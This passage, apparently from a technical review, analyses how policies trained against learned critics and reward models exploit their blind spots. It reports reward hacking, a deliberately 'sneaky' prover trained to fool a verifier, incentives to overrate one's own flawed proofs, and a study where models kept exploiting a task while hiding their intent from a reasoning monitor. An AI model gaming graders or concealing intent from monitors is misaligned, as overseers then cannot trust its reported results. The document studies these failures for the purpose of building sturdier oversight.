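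The other view is that formal checking moves the problem from the proof to the statement. This is most convincing when the policy writes both. The same difficulty arises in software, where the statement describes what a program should do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can satisfy a verifier by writing descriptions so weak that almost any program meets them. A person or another model then has to judge whether the statement matches what was intended. When nobody has formalized a problem, developers still depend on models that grade informal proofs.

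Formal checking at least leaves a smaller problem, since a theorem statement is usually much shorter than its proof and needs checking only once. Recent models also make far fewer translation mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each. It rejected another 54 that compiled, but reviewers later found the translation at fault in only 4 of those cases. The review was not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and it does not show how many wrong translations GPT-5.2 accepted.

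Those errors would matter most in training, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a translator against their judges. In their human audit of the older agent, 3 of the 70 translations that both judges accepted were wrong.

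## Using several critics, rotating them, and holding some back

Suppose three critics each miss 30% of the errors of some type, and a step passes only if all three accept it. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of those errors pass (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three miss the same errors, 30% pass, and the two extra critics use more compute without catching any more errors.

Real critics fall between these extremes. In a variant of Gutiérrez's formula, the critics share a single verdict on a fraction ρ of the errors and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two critics' misses is then ρ, and m critics together pass this share of the errors:

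0.3ρ + (1 − ρ) · 0.3^m

| Correlation between misses | One critic | Three critics | Ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 16% | 15% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three critics roughly halve the number of errors that pass, and seven more barely help.

Training can make the errors that every critic misses a larger share of the output. Suppose a policy's output is 80% correct and 20% errors of this type, and each critic scores correct work 0.9 and the errors it catches 0.1. If missed errors also score 0.9, even very strong training leaves errors at 7% of the output with one critic and 0.7% with three independent ones. If missed errors score 1.0, then at β = 0.02 errors reach 92% of the output with one critic and 50% with three.

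### Averages, vetoes and penalties for disagreement

When critics give numbers, developers need a rule for combining them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

average − λ · variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Here are invented scores for the step that divides by x − 2 and for a careful split into cases, with λ at 0.5.

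| Step | Critics' scores | Average | Lowest | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful split | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Faulty division, one critic objects | 0.98, 0.97, 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Faulty division, no critic objects | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Averaging the scores favors the faulty division, because high scores from two lenient critics outweigh the third critic's low score. The other two rules favor the careful split. If no critic gives the faulty division a low score, all three rules favor it.

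Taking the lowest score also increases false alarms. Suppose each critic independently rejects 10% of valid steps. One critic then passes 35% of fully valid ten-step solutions, while three critics that can each veto a step pass only 4%. The policy would learn to avoid any step that one of the critics rejects, even if it is valid.

The scores must also share a scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model trained on comparisons can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, which makes the lowest score across models meaningless. They trained their models to keep scores near zero to prevent this. PRMs can have a similar problem. The Skywork and Qwen critics that Tiwari and colleagues attacked miss different errors, which is what an ensemble needs, but their scores measure different things, so the lower score might come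 from the stricter scale.

### What ensembles did in training

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. Each of their ensembles had five small reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

They first tested best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500. Neither the lowest-score rule nor the disagreement penalty led to overoptimization, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models finished about 30% above single models with clean labels and about 75% above them with noisy ones. In PPO training, the same two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2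 to prevent overoptimization, and this noticeably lowered its final performance.

These conditions suit ensembles. The reversed labels followed no pattern, whereas real annotators may share a preference that every member of the ensemble learns.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

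Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the reward used for training rose. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles from separate pretraining runs.

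Some exploits fooled every member of the ensemble, though they were mostly crude and should be the easiest kind to catch. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree usefully on text similar to their training data but make the same extrapolation errors on text far from it.

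*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice to use several reward models, recommending three to five because exploits that fool one rarely fool all. The list and length exploits are exceptions, and training favors exploits that fool every model.

Ensembles that use less compute could make the overlap worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate models. But the heads share nearly all their parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this leads to shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other designs, including ensembles of small add-on modules, and notes that ensembles often still add overhead in training or inference. All these experiments used reward models that judge whole answers, so the benefit for PRMs remains uncertain.

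### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were wrong on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

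Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a majority vote can still be wrong when many models choose the same tempting answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

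Using another developer's model removes only part of the overlap in errors. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Typical pairs of models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often.

For critics, this measure leaves out something important. A critic that only accepts or rejects steps has one way to be wrong about a flawed step, so two critics that both misjudge it always agree. What matters is how often they misjudge the same steps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that captures this too:

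κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two critics would agree if each kept its accuracy but they erred independently. Two critics that each miss 30% of errors would agree on 58% of those errors by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. For two equally accurate critics with yes-or-no verdicts, κ equals ρ in the table at the start of this section.

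Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers note that this could weaken panels of AI judges just as people come to rely on them more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical for human forecasters. None of these studies measured how often critics accept the same flawed step in a proof, so their figures can't be used directly in the table.

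There is better evidence that a dissimilar judge is less lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Kim and colleagues suggest this likely happens because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

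This is a concern when developers build the critic from the same model as the policy, as Gao and colleagues did in the run that ended in emoji. Using a critic from a different model family should help on average, but the choice of family matters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges of the same size from different families differed widely.

### Changing the critic during training

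*Rotation* means using one critic for some training updates and another for the next. It takes less compute than an ensemble because only one critic runs at a time. An exploit that works against only one critic stops being rewarded whenever another takes over.

If each update uses one of three critics at random, the expected reward is the average of their scores, so rotation has the same weakness as averaging. GRPO can make it worse. Suppose half of a group of solutions use the faulty division and half use the careful split, with scores from the earlier table in which one critic rates the division below the split. GRPO's scaling gives the faulty solutions +1 under each of the two lenient critics and −1 under the third, for an average of +⅓. If the third critic lowered its score for the division from 0.36 to 0.20, the ensemble's average would be higher for the careful split. Under rotation,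 the division would still average +⅓, because the scaling removes the size of the gap between each critic's scores.

A developer who changes critics every few hundred updates may be too late, since one of Cheng and colleagues' policies collapsed within five updates. Once a policy gives every problem the same stock reply, GRPO has no differences between replies to learn from, whichever critic is active.

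Rotating critics does not discourage an error that every critic accepts. Only this kind of error never loses reward, so the policy can learn it without detecting which critic is active.

Evidence on rotating whole critics is scarce. The closest experiment kept the same judge and changed what it rewarded. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading answers against lists of criteria. At each update, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on separate benchmarks but had no influence on training. The table gives averages from late in training for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

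| Criteria left out | Claude's score, medical | Criteria only GPT-4o-mini credited, medical | Claude's score, science | Criteria only GPT-4o-mini credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Leaving out half the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full list of criteria and 16.4 points with half of them left out. The peak scores were about the same. On medical questions, the smallest policy gained nothing with half the criteria left out.

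Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each is independently absent half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which raises the chance to 50% and further improved Claude's score. Critics with the same blind spot are like duplicate criteria that are never all absent, because one of the critics is always active.

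Developers can also change the reward in response to exploits they observe. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties for new exploits during training. In counseling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. But they only work on exploits the policy already shows across a series of outputs.

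### Reading the gap between two critics

A *held-out critic* scores the policy's output but plays no part in training the policy or selecting its output. At regular points in training, developers can give the same solutions to the training critic and the held-out critic and compare their pass rates. To see why this is useful, suppose the held-out critic catches every error in the earlier invented example of 1,000 solutions.

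| | Training critic passes | Held-out critic passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 point |
| After, if only the mix changes | 99.6% | 98.6% | 1.0 point |
| After, if subtle errors multiply | 99.6% | 97.1% | 2.5 points |

The gap equals the share of all solutions that contain an error only the training critic misses. It stays constant if training only removes errors that critic catches, and widens if the errors it misses become more common. An imperfect held-out critic shrinks the gap, and one with the same blind spot as the training critic reduces it to zero.

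The change in the gap is more informative than its size, because one critic may be stricter than the other. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared three reward models with a rule-based check while training a policy to operate a computer. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose over 75 training steps, averaged across three applications.

| Reward model used in training | Rise according to that model | Rise according to the rules | Difference |
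|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules did throughout, so the size of the gap between them would never have raised suspicion. With CUAJudge, the policy improved somewhat, but five sixths of the apparent progress was unconfirmed.

The clearest warning is a held-out score that falls while the training score rises. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the full list of criteria, the score from Claude, the held-out judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could.

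A gap between the training judge and held-out judges doesn't show what kind of error is growing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three held-out judges rejected it. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something absent or merely implied as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. Many of these resemble subtle errors more than padding or empty replies. The proportions hardly changed during training, so the answers of the policy trained with the weak judge received more false credits of the same kinds. This is evidence against a shift between types, at least at this level of detail.

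The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The paper concludes that these failures are inherent to grading against criteria. But both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model lacks.

### When a held-out critic shares the blind spot

A held-out critic can share a preference with the training critic even if the policy was never trained against the held-out one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Policies learned to exploit some of these biases and did worse on tests close to the training task. But some of the policies' scores barely fell on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers. The researchers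 suspect that this model favored the same features.

Instructions can cause the same problem, because a held-out critic that grades with the training critic's rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, while strong judges without it preferred the starting model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

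Shared training data has a milder effect. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. They found more reward hacking when they evaluated with PaLM 2.

### Selection uses up a held-out critic

A held-out critic is no longer held out once developers use its scores to choose a checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint this way is a form of best-of-N, applied to checkpoints instead of solutions.

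Part of the damage is due to luck. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. The peak scores in Yang and colleagues' study have some of this bias, because each is the highest of about 30 measurements. The study's averages over a fixed period late in training avoid it.

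Using fresh test problems removes the luck, but the held-out critic still has the same blind spots. Suppose one checkpoint is right on 70% of problems and makes errors that the critic misses on another 1%, while a second is right on 68% and makes such errors on 4%. The critic scores them 71% and 72%, so the developers choose the worse one. A single choice optimizes against the critic far less than hundreds of training updates do. But developers also compare learning rates, datasets and reward formulas, and every decision based on the same critic favors models whose errors it misses.

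To keep the final measurement independent, developers need one critic for deciding when to stop training and another for reporting the result. They might also decide when to stop without a critic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, then measures how much less probable those answers are when the criteria are removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the held-out judges' score, so developers could have used it to decide when to stop and kept those judges for the final measurement.

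Developers can also withhold part of the output from the graders. OpenAI said in September 2026 that during training its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The reward can't directly favor reasoning that a grader would score highly, although it can still affect the reasoning through the answer. This makes a critic that reads the reasoning more useful as an independent check. Developers who train against a step-level critic don't have this option, because that critic has to read the steps it scores.

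## Retraining the critic as the policy improves

Developers can try to repair a critic as well as measure what it misses. They collect the policy's newest output, label the errors that the critic accepted, retrain the critic on those labels, and resume training the policy. The policy then changes again, so they repeat the cycle.

As a hypothetical example of what this could achieve, suppose a policy starts out 80% correct and the critic misses three types of error, A, B and C. The critic scores these errors 1.0 and correct work 0.9. The developers train the policy hard, with β at 0.02. They then repair the critic's largest blind spot and train again from the starting model.

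| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Trained with the original critic | 72% | 7% | 0.7% | 80% |
| Trained after a repair for A | 0% | 26% | 2.6% | 29% |
| Trained after repairs for A and B | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Each repair moves the remaining errors into a rarer blind spot. Retraining can still be worth doing, because total error falls from 80% to under 4% over the two repairs, even though Type C becomes five times as common.

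The newest output matters because training makes Type C errors easier to find. In the example, they appear in one of every 5,000 solutions from the starting policy, but in one of every 28 by the last row. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a critic that writes its own grading criteria improved more when it trained on the current policy's responses, and further training on an older policy's responses could make it worse. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a PRM was trained on 10,000 attempts and then left unchanged. The process reward kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper lists drift away from the PRM's training data as one possible cause.

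### Someone has to find the missed errors

The table assumes that the developers know which accepted solutions are wrong. The critic can't tell them, because it has just accepted those solutions.

Reading accepted solutions at random is a slow way to find errors. If 1% of them contain an error, a reader has to check 100 on average to find one, and 50,000 to collect 500 examples for retraining. If retraining then halves the error rate, collecting the next 500 examples means reading twice as many solutions. Missed errors can also stay rare throughout training if the critic scores them only as high as correct work.

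Developers therefore look for cheaper labels, but each source misses some errors. Checking against known final answers misses invalid steps that lead to the right result. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains its reward model on comparisons between successive versions of the policy. If such a comparison treats the newer response as better, it labels an exploit that the policy has just learned as good work.

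### How DeepSeek trained its proof critic

DeepSeek had given up on PRMs while developing R1, but it returned to learned critics for mathematical proofs, where there is often no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes proofs in ordinary language and a generative critic that lists the faults it finds in each proof, then scores the proof as a whole. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0.

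The team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing model, and had mathematicians score a sample. If the critic used the required format, its reward was

1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

This reward had a loophole because it did not depend on the critic's reasons for its score. For the solution that loses a root by dividing by x − 2, the critic could correctly give a score of 0, identify a nonexistent factoring error as the cause, and still receive the full reward. A policy that followed this critique would revise the factoring instead of the division.

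To close the loophole, the team used expert-graded analyses to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the critic's analysis and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. When the team multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the critic was trained to raise this same rating, some of the rise may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier without being better. Meta-verification made the critic's reasons more reliable, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so it got no better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

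The team then trained the policy against the critic. When the policy had to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the critic could easily find flaws. The reward therefore included a self-assessment:

0.76 · (critic's score) + 0.24 · (agreement of the self-score with the critic's score) · (meta-verifier's mark)

The formula rewards the policy for agreeing with the critic, so the policy earns more by not admitting errors the critic misses. If the critic catches a flaw and gives the proof 0, a policy that admits the flaw can earn 0.24, and one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. If the critic misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, a policy that also gives itself 1 can earn the full reward, while one that correctly gives itself 0 earns only 0.76.

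In each round, the team trained the critic first and then started the policy from the critic's weights. The new proofs needed labels for the next round. Human annotators provided them at first, with several of the critic's analyses to point out possible faults. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The critic analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most reviews confirm it.
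3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no attempt finds a genuine fault, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

### An error that all 64 attempts miss

Repetition helps if the critic catches an error some of the time. The table assumes 64 independent attempts, the number DeepSeek used in its final search for proofs.

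| Chance that one attempt catches the error | Chance that all 64 miss it |
|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.0001% |
| 5% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% |

An error that the critic catches only one time in twenty can become a correctly labelled example, and retraining on it can teach the critic to catch the error on the first attempt. This can improve a critic without human labels.

The labeling procedure fails when a proof contains an error that the critic never catches. Every verification attempt passes the proof, so the procedure labels it 1 (correct), and retraining rewards the critic for accepting it. The meta-verifier doesn't help, because it reviews only the faults that the critic reports. If the error also earns the policy a high reward, each round can add more mislabeled proofs.

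The same error could get through the final search. DeepSeek started with 64 proofs per problem, and the critic analysed each one 64 times. In each round, DeepSeek took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, guided by the critic's analyses. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses, so it could produce up to 8,256 proofs for one problem. Suppose the policy can't solve the problem, but each proof has an independent one-in-5,000 chance of containing only flaws that the critic never catches. The search would accept a false proof 81% of the time.

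The human grading is reassuring on this point, but the sample is small. Experts marked the best proofs for 24 competition problems and found 20 fully correct, each of which had passed all 64 attempts. For the other four, the policy typically identified the real faults itself. The team reports no flawed proof that passed every attempt. With 20 correct proofs out of 20, the failure rate among proofs that pass every attempt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

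Not all of DeepSeek's results come from human graders.

| Problems | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, part of another |
| Putnam 2024, a university competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of a Google DeepMind system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
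| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | DeepSeek's critic, majority of 8 analyses | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five topics |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | DeepSeek's critic, majority of 32 analyses | Higher scores with more rounds of revision |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90, so the system clearly writes many valid proofs. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weaker evidence, because only DeepSeek's policy was trained against this line of critics. The paper also doesn't compare the retrained critic with a fixed one, so the strong results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

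### A prover trained to deceive

Another way to find errors the critic misses is to train a model to make them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a much smaller critic to judge. A prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for solutions that convinced the critic, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

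In each round, the team trained a critic on solutions, half of them correct, from the starting model and earlier provers, and then trained a prover against it. Both models began each round from their original weights, so only the collection of solutions carried over. Nobody has to locate the flaw in a sneaky solution to label it, because a wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error and a high score shows that the critic missed it.

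To test the critics from five rounds, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a critic that had used about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A critic with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Both critics became harder to fool, though an attack that fails in 8,000 steps might succeed with more.

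The method did not work in every setting. A critic as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. With a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty whenever the prover's answer didn't fit its role, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1.

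The errors that still fooled the critic became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be sound apart from a single flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 scored short portions of these solutions for validity, the average score rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw that the small critic had missed. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became worse at judging sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

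This is good evidence that fixing a critic's obvious weaknesses leaves subtler ones for a policy trained to exploit them. But training rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary policy would make such errors.

The game also affected readability. A prover trained only on final answers became the most accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible solutions. Contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them. At the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only on answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

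All the labels came from final answers, so the critic could still learn to accept an invalid step, such as the division by x − 2, when it led to the right answer.

### Critics that learn during the same run

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, updates its critic throughout the training run. It relies on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which derives step scores from a critic trained only on final answers. This critic is a language model, and its score for a solution y is

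c · log(π_critic(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and c is a constant. Training adjusts the critic until this score predicts whether the answer is right. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, PRIME derives these rewards during training from final-answer labels alone.

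With retraining, the critic can learn about new errors as soon as they lead to wrong answers. But every update also gives it positive examples of invalid steps that lead to right answers.

*RL Tango* (2025) replaces this scoring critic with a generative one that judges each step in words and then gives a final verdict. The critic updates once for every three updates of the policy. It earns reward for a correct final verdict and proper format, but nothing checks its step judgments. It can therefore earn reward for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which is the loophole DeepSeek closed with its meta-verifier.

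Early in training, most of the policy's answers were wrong, so the critic learned to mark everything incorrect. Giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer, correct or incorrect, stopped this. After 200 policy updates, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on answers alone.

Another test used a small task with exact step labels, in which the policy had to take the last letter of each word and join the letters. The critic became better at judging steps, even though it trained only on final verdicts. It soon stopped improving when the policy was frozen. When the critic was frozen instead, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and ended up less accurate than it did when training on answers alone.

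This result shows that updating the critic can improve its step judgments, but the task makes that easy. A wrong letter gives a wrong answer, so the final answer reveals almost every bad step. The frozen critic was also inaccurate from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about how an accurate frozen critic would perform.

The main experiment only weakly tests resistance to exploitation, because the critic's share of the training signal started at 10% and decayed to 0.1%, partly to limit reward hacking. *RL Tango* argues that PRIME is easier to exploit because its scores are deterministic, while a generative critic's verdicts vary. That variation only helps if the critic sometimes catches the error. The comparison between the two methods measures accuracy, not exploitation.

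### What proof graders learn from their labels

Retraining a critic on more labels doesn't guarantee that it learns the mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a 30-billion-parameter critic on proofs with human labels. They tested it on other proofs and on a set of solutions, half of them correct, to problems with known final answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted solutions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepted.

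| Critic | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, answers | Recall, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, untrained | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Ordinary prompt, trained | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |

Training the critic more than doubled its precision on proofs but hardly changed it on final answers, where accepting solutions at random would give 50%. A stricter prompt had a similar effect without training. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the critic learned to reject proofs that looked incomplete and became better calibrated, rather than better at mathematics.

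The labels make such shortcuts possible. On the same dataset's test split, a rule that checked only for the word "triangle" and a row of three dashes was right 65% of the time. Models often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote more correct proofs often separated sections with dashes. A critic that learns the dash pattern gains a new blind spot, because any policy can add dashes.

Developers who use language models as labellers also need to check the labels. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a total of five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, and the team accepted 18 groups, in which human judgments agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time on average. Training on about 20,900 such examples raised the largest critic's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on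 a test set with human labels.

These labels are good enough to improve a critic, but the unanimity rule removes many of the examples that matter most for blind spots. It discards a proof when only some judges catch an error, and keeps the proof as correct when all of them miss it. DeepSeek's procedure handles disagreement better because it can keep a proof when only a few attempts find a confirmed fault.

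The ProofVerifier critics also exploited a loophole in their own reward. Because the reward depended only on the verdict, they could earn it with repetitive or malformed reasoning that happened to end correctly, and severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 updates. The team added another model to reject such text, but that model checks fluency, so an invented but well-written fault could still earn reward.

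Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) kept their critic fixed in *QED-Nano*, which makes it a useful comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write olympiad proofs. During training, GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof against a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini also graded the final tests. After reinforcement learning, the policy's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench.

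An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the policy was exploiting Gemini. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, though Gemini sometimes scored the proofs slightly higher. They disagreed widely only on a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't regard this solution as deliberate hacking, since other models tried similar approaches.

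The grader accepted a subtle error, whether or not the error was deliberate, but one case can't show that training made such errors more common. The check also compared the evaluator with Gemini rather than with GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward during training. Still, the run is evidence that a small policy can improve against a fixed grader without collapsing, so a good result with a retrained critic doesn't by itself prove that the retraining was necessary.

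### Closing a blind spot or moving it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that errors move. After a policy had learned to exploit a flawed reward, the researchers blocked two of three families of exploit, and the hacking concentrated on the family that still earned reward. When they rewarded only correct work, the policy largely stopped using the exploits but kept the ability, and it quickly resumed using them once exploits were rewarded again.

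A critic trained only on the policy's newest output may lose the ability to detect an error once the policy stops making it, and the policy could then start making that error again. Kirchner and colleagues guarded against this by keeping solutions from all previous provers in the critic's training data.

A policy can also change what it shows to the critic. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only its actions. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models could learn to keep exploiting the task, which still earned reward, without revealing their intent in the reasoning.

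Kirchner and colleagues have the best evidence that retraining closes some blind spots, because they repeated the same kinds of attack on the critic from every round. Most other teams report the critic's accuracy or the policy's final score, but a critic can become more accurate by catching more of the common errors while still missing the rare ones that training favours. The critic's scores don't show whether blind spots have closed either, since they come from a different critic after each update. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that repairing an evaluator may change the problem the policy is optimizing. If the average score falls after an update, the policy may have become worse, or the new critic may have found errors the old one missed.

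## When the policy reasons better than its critic

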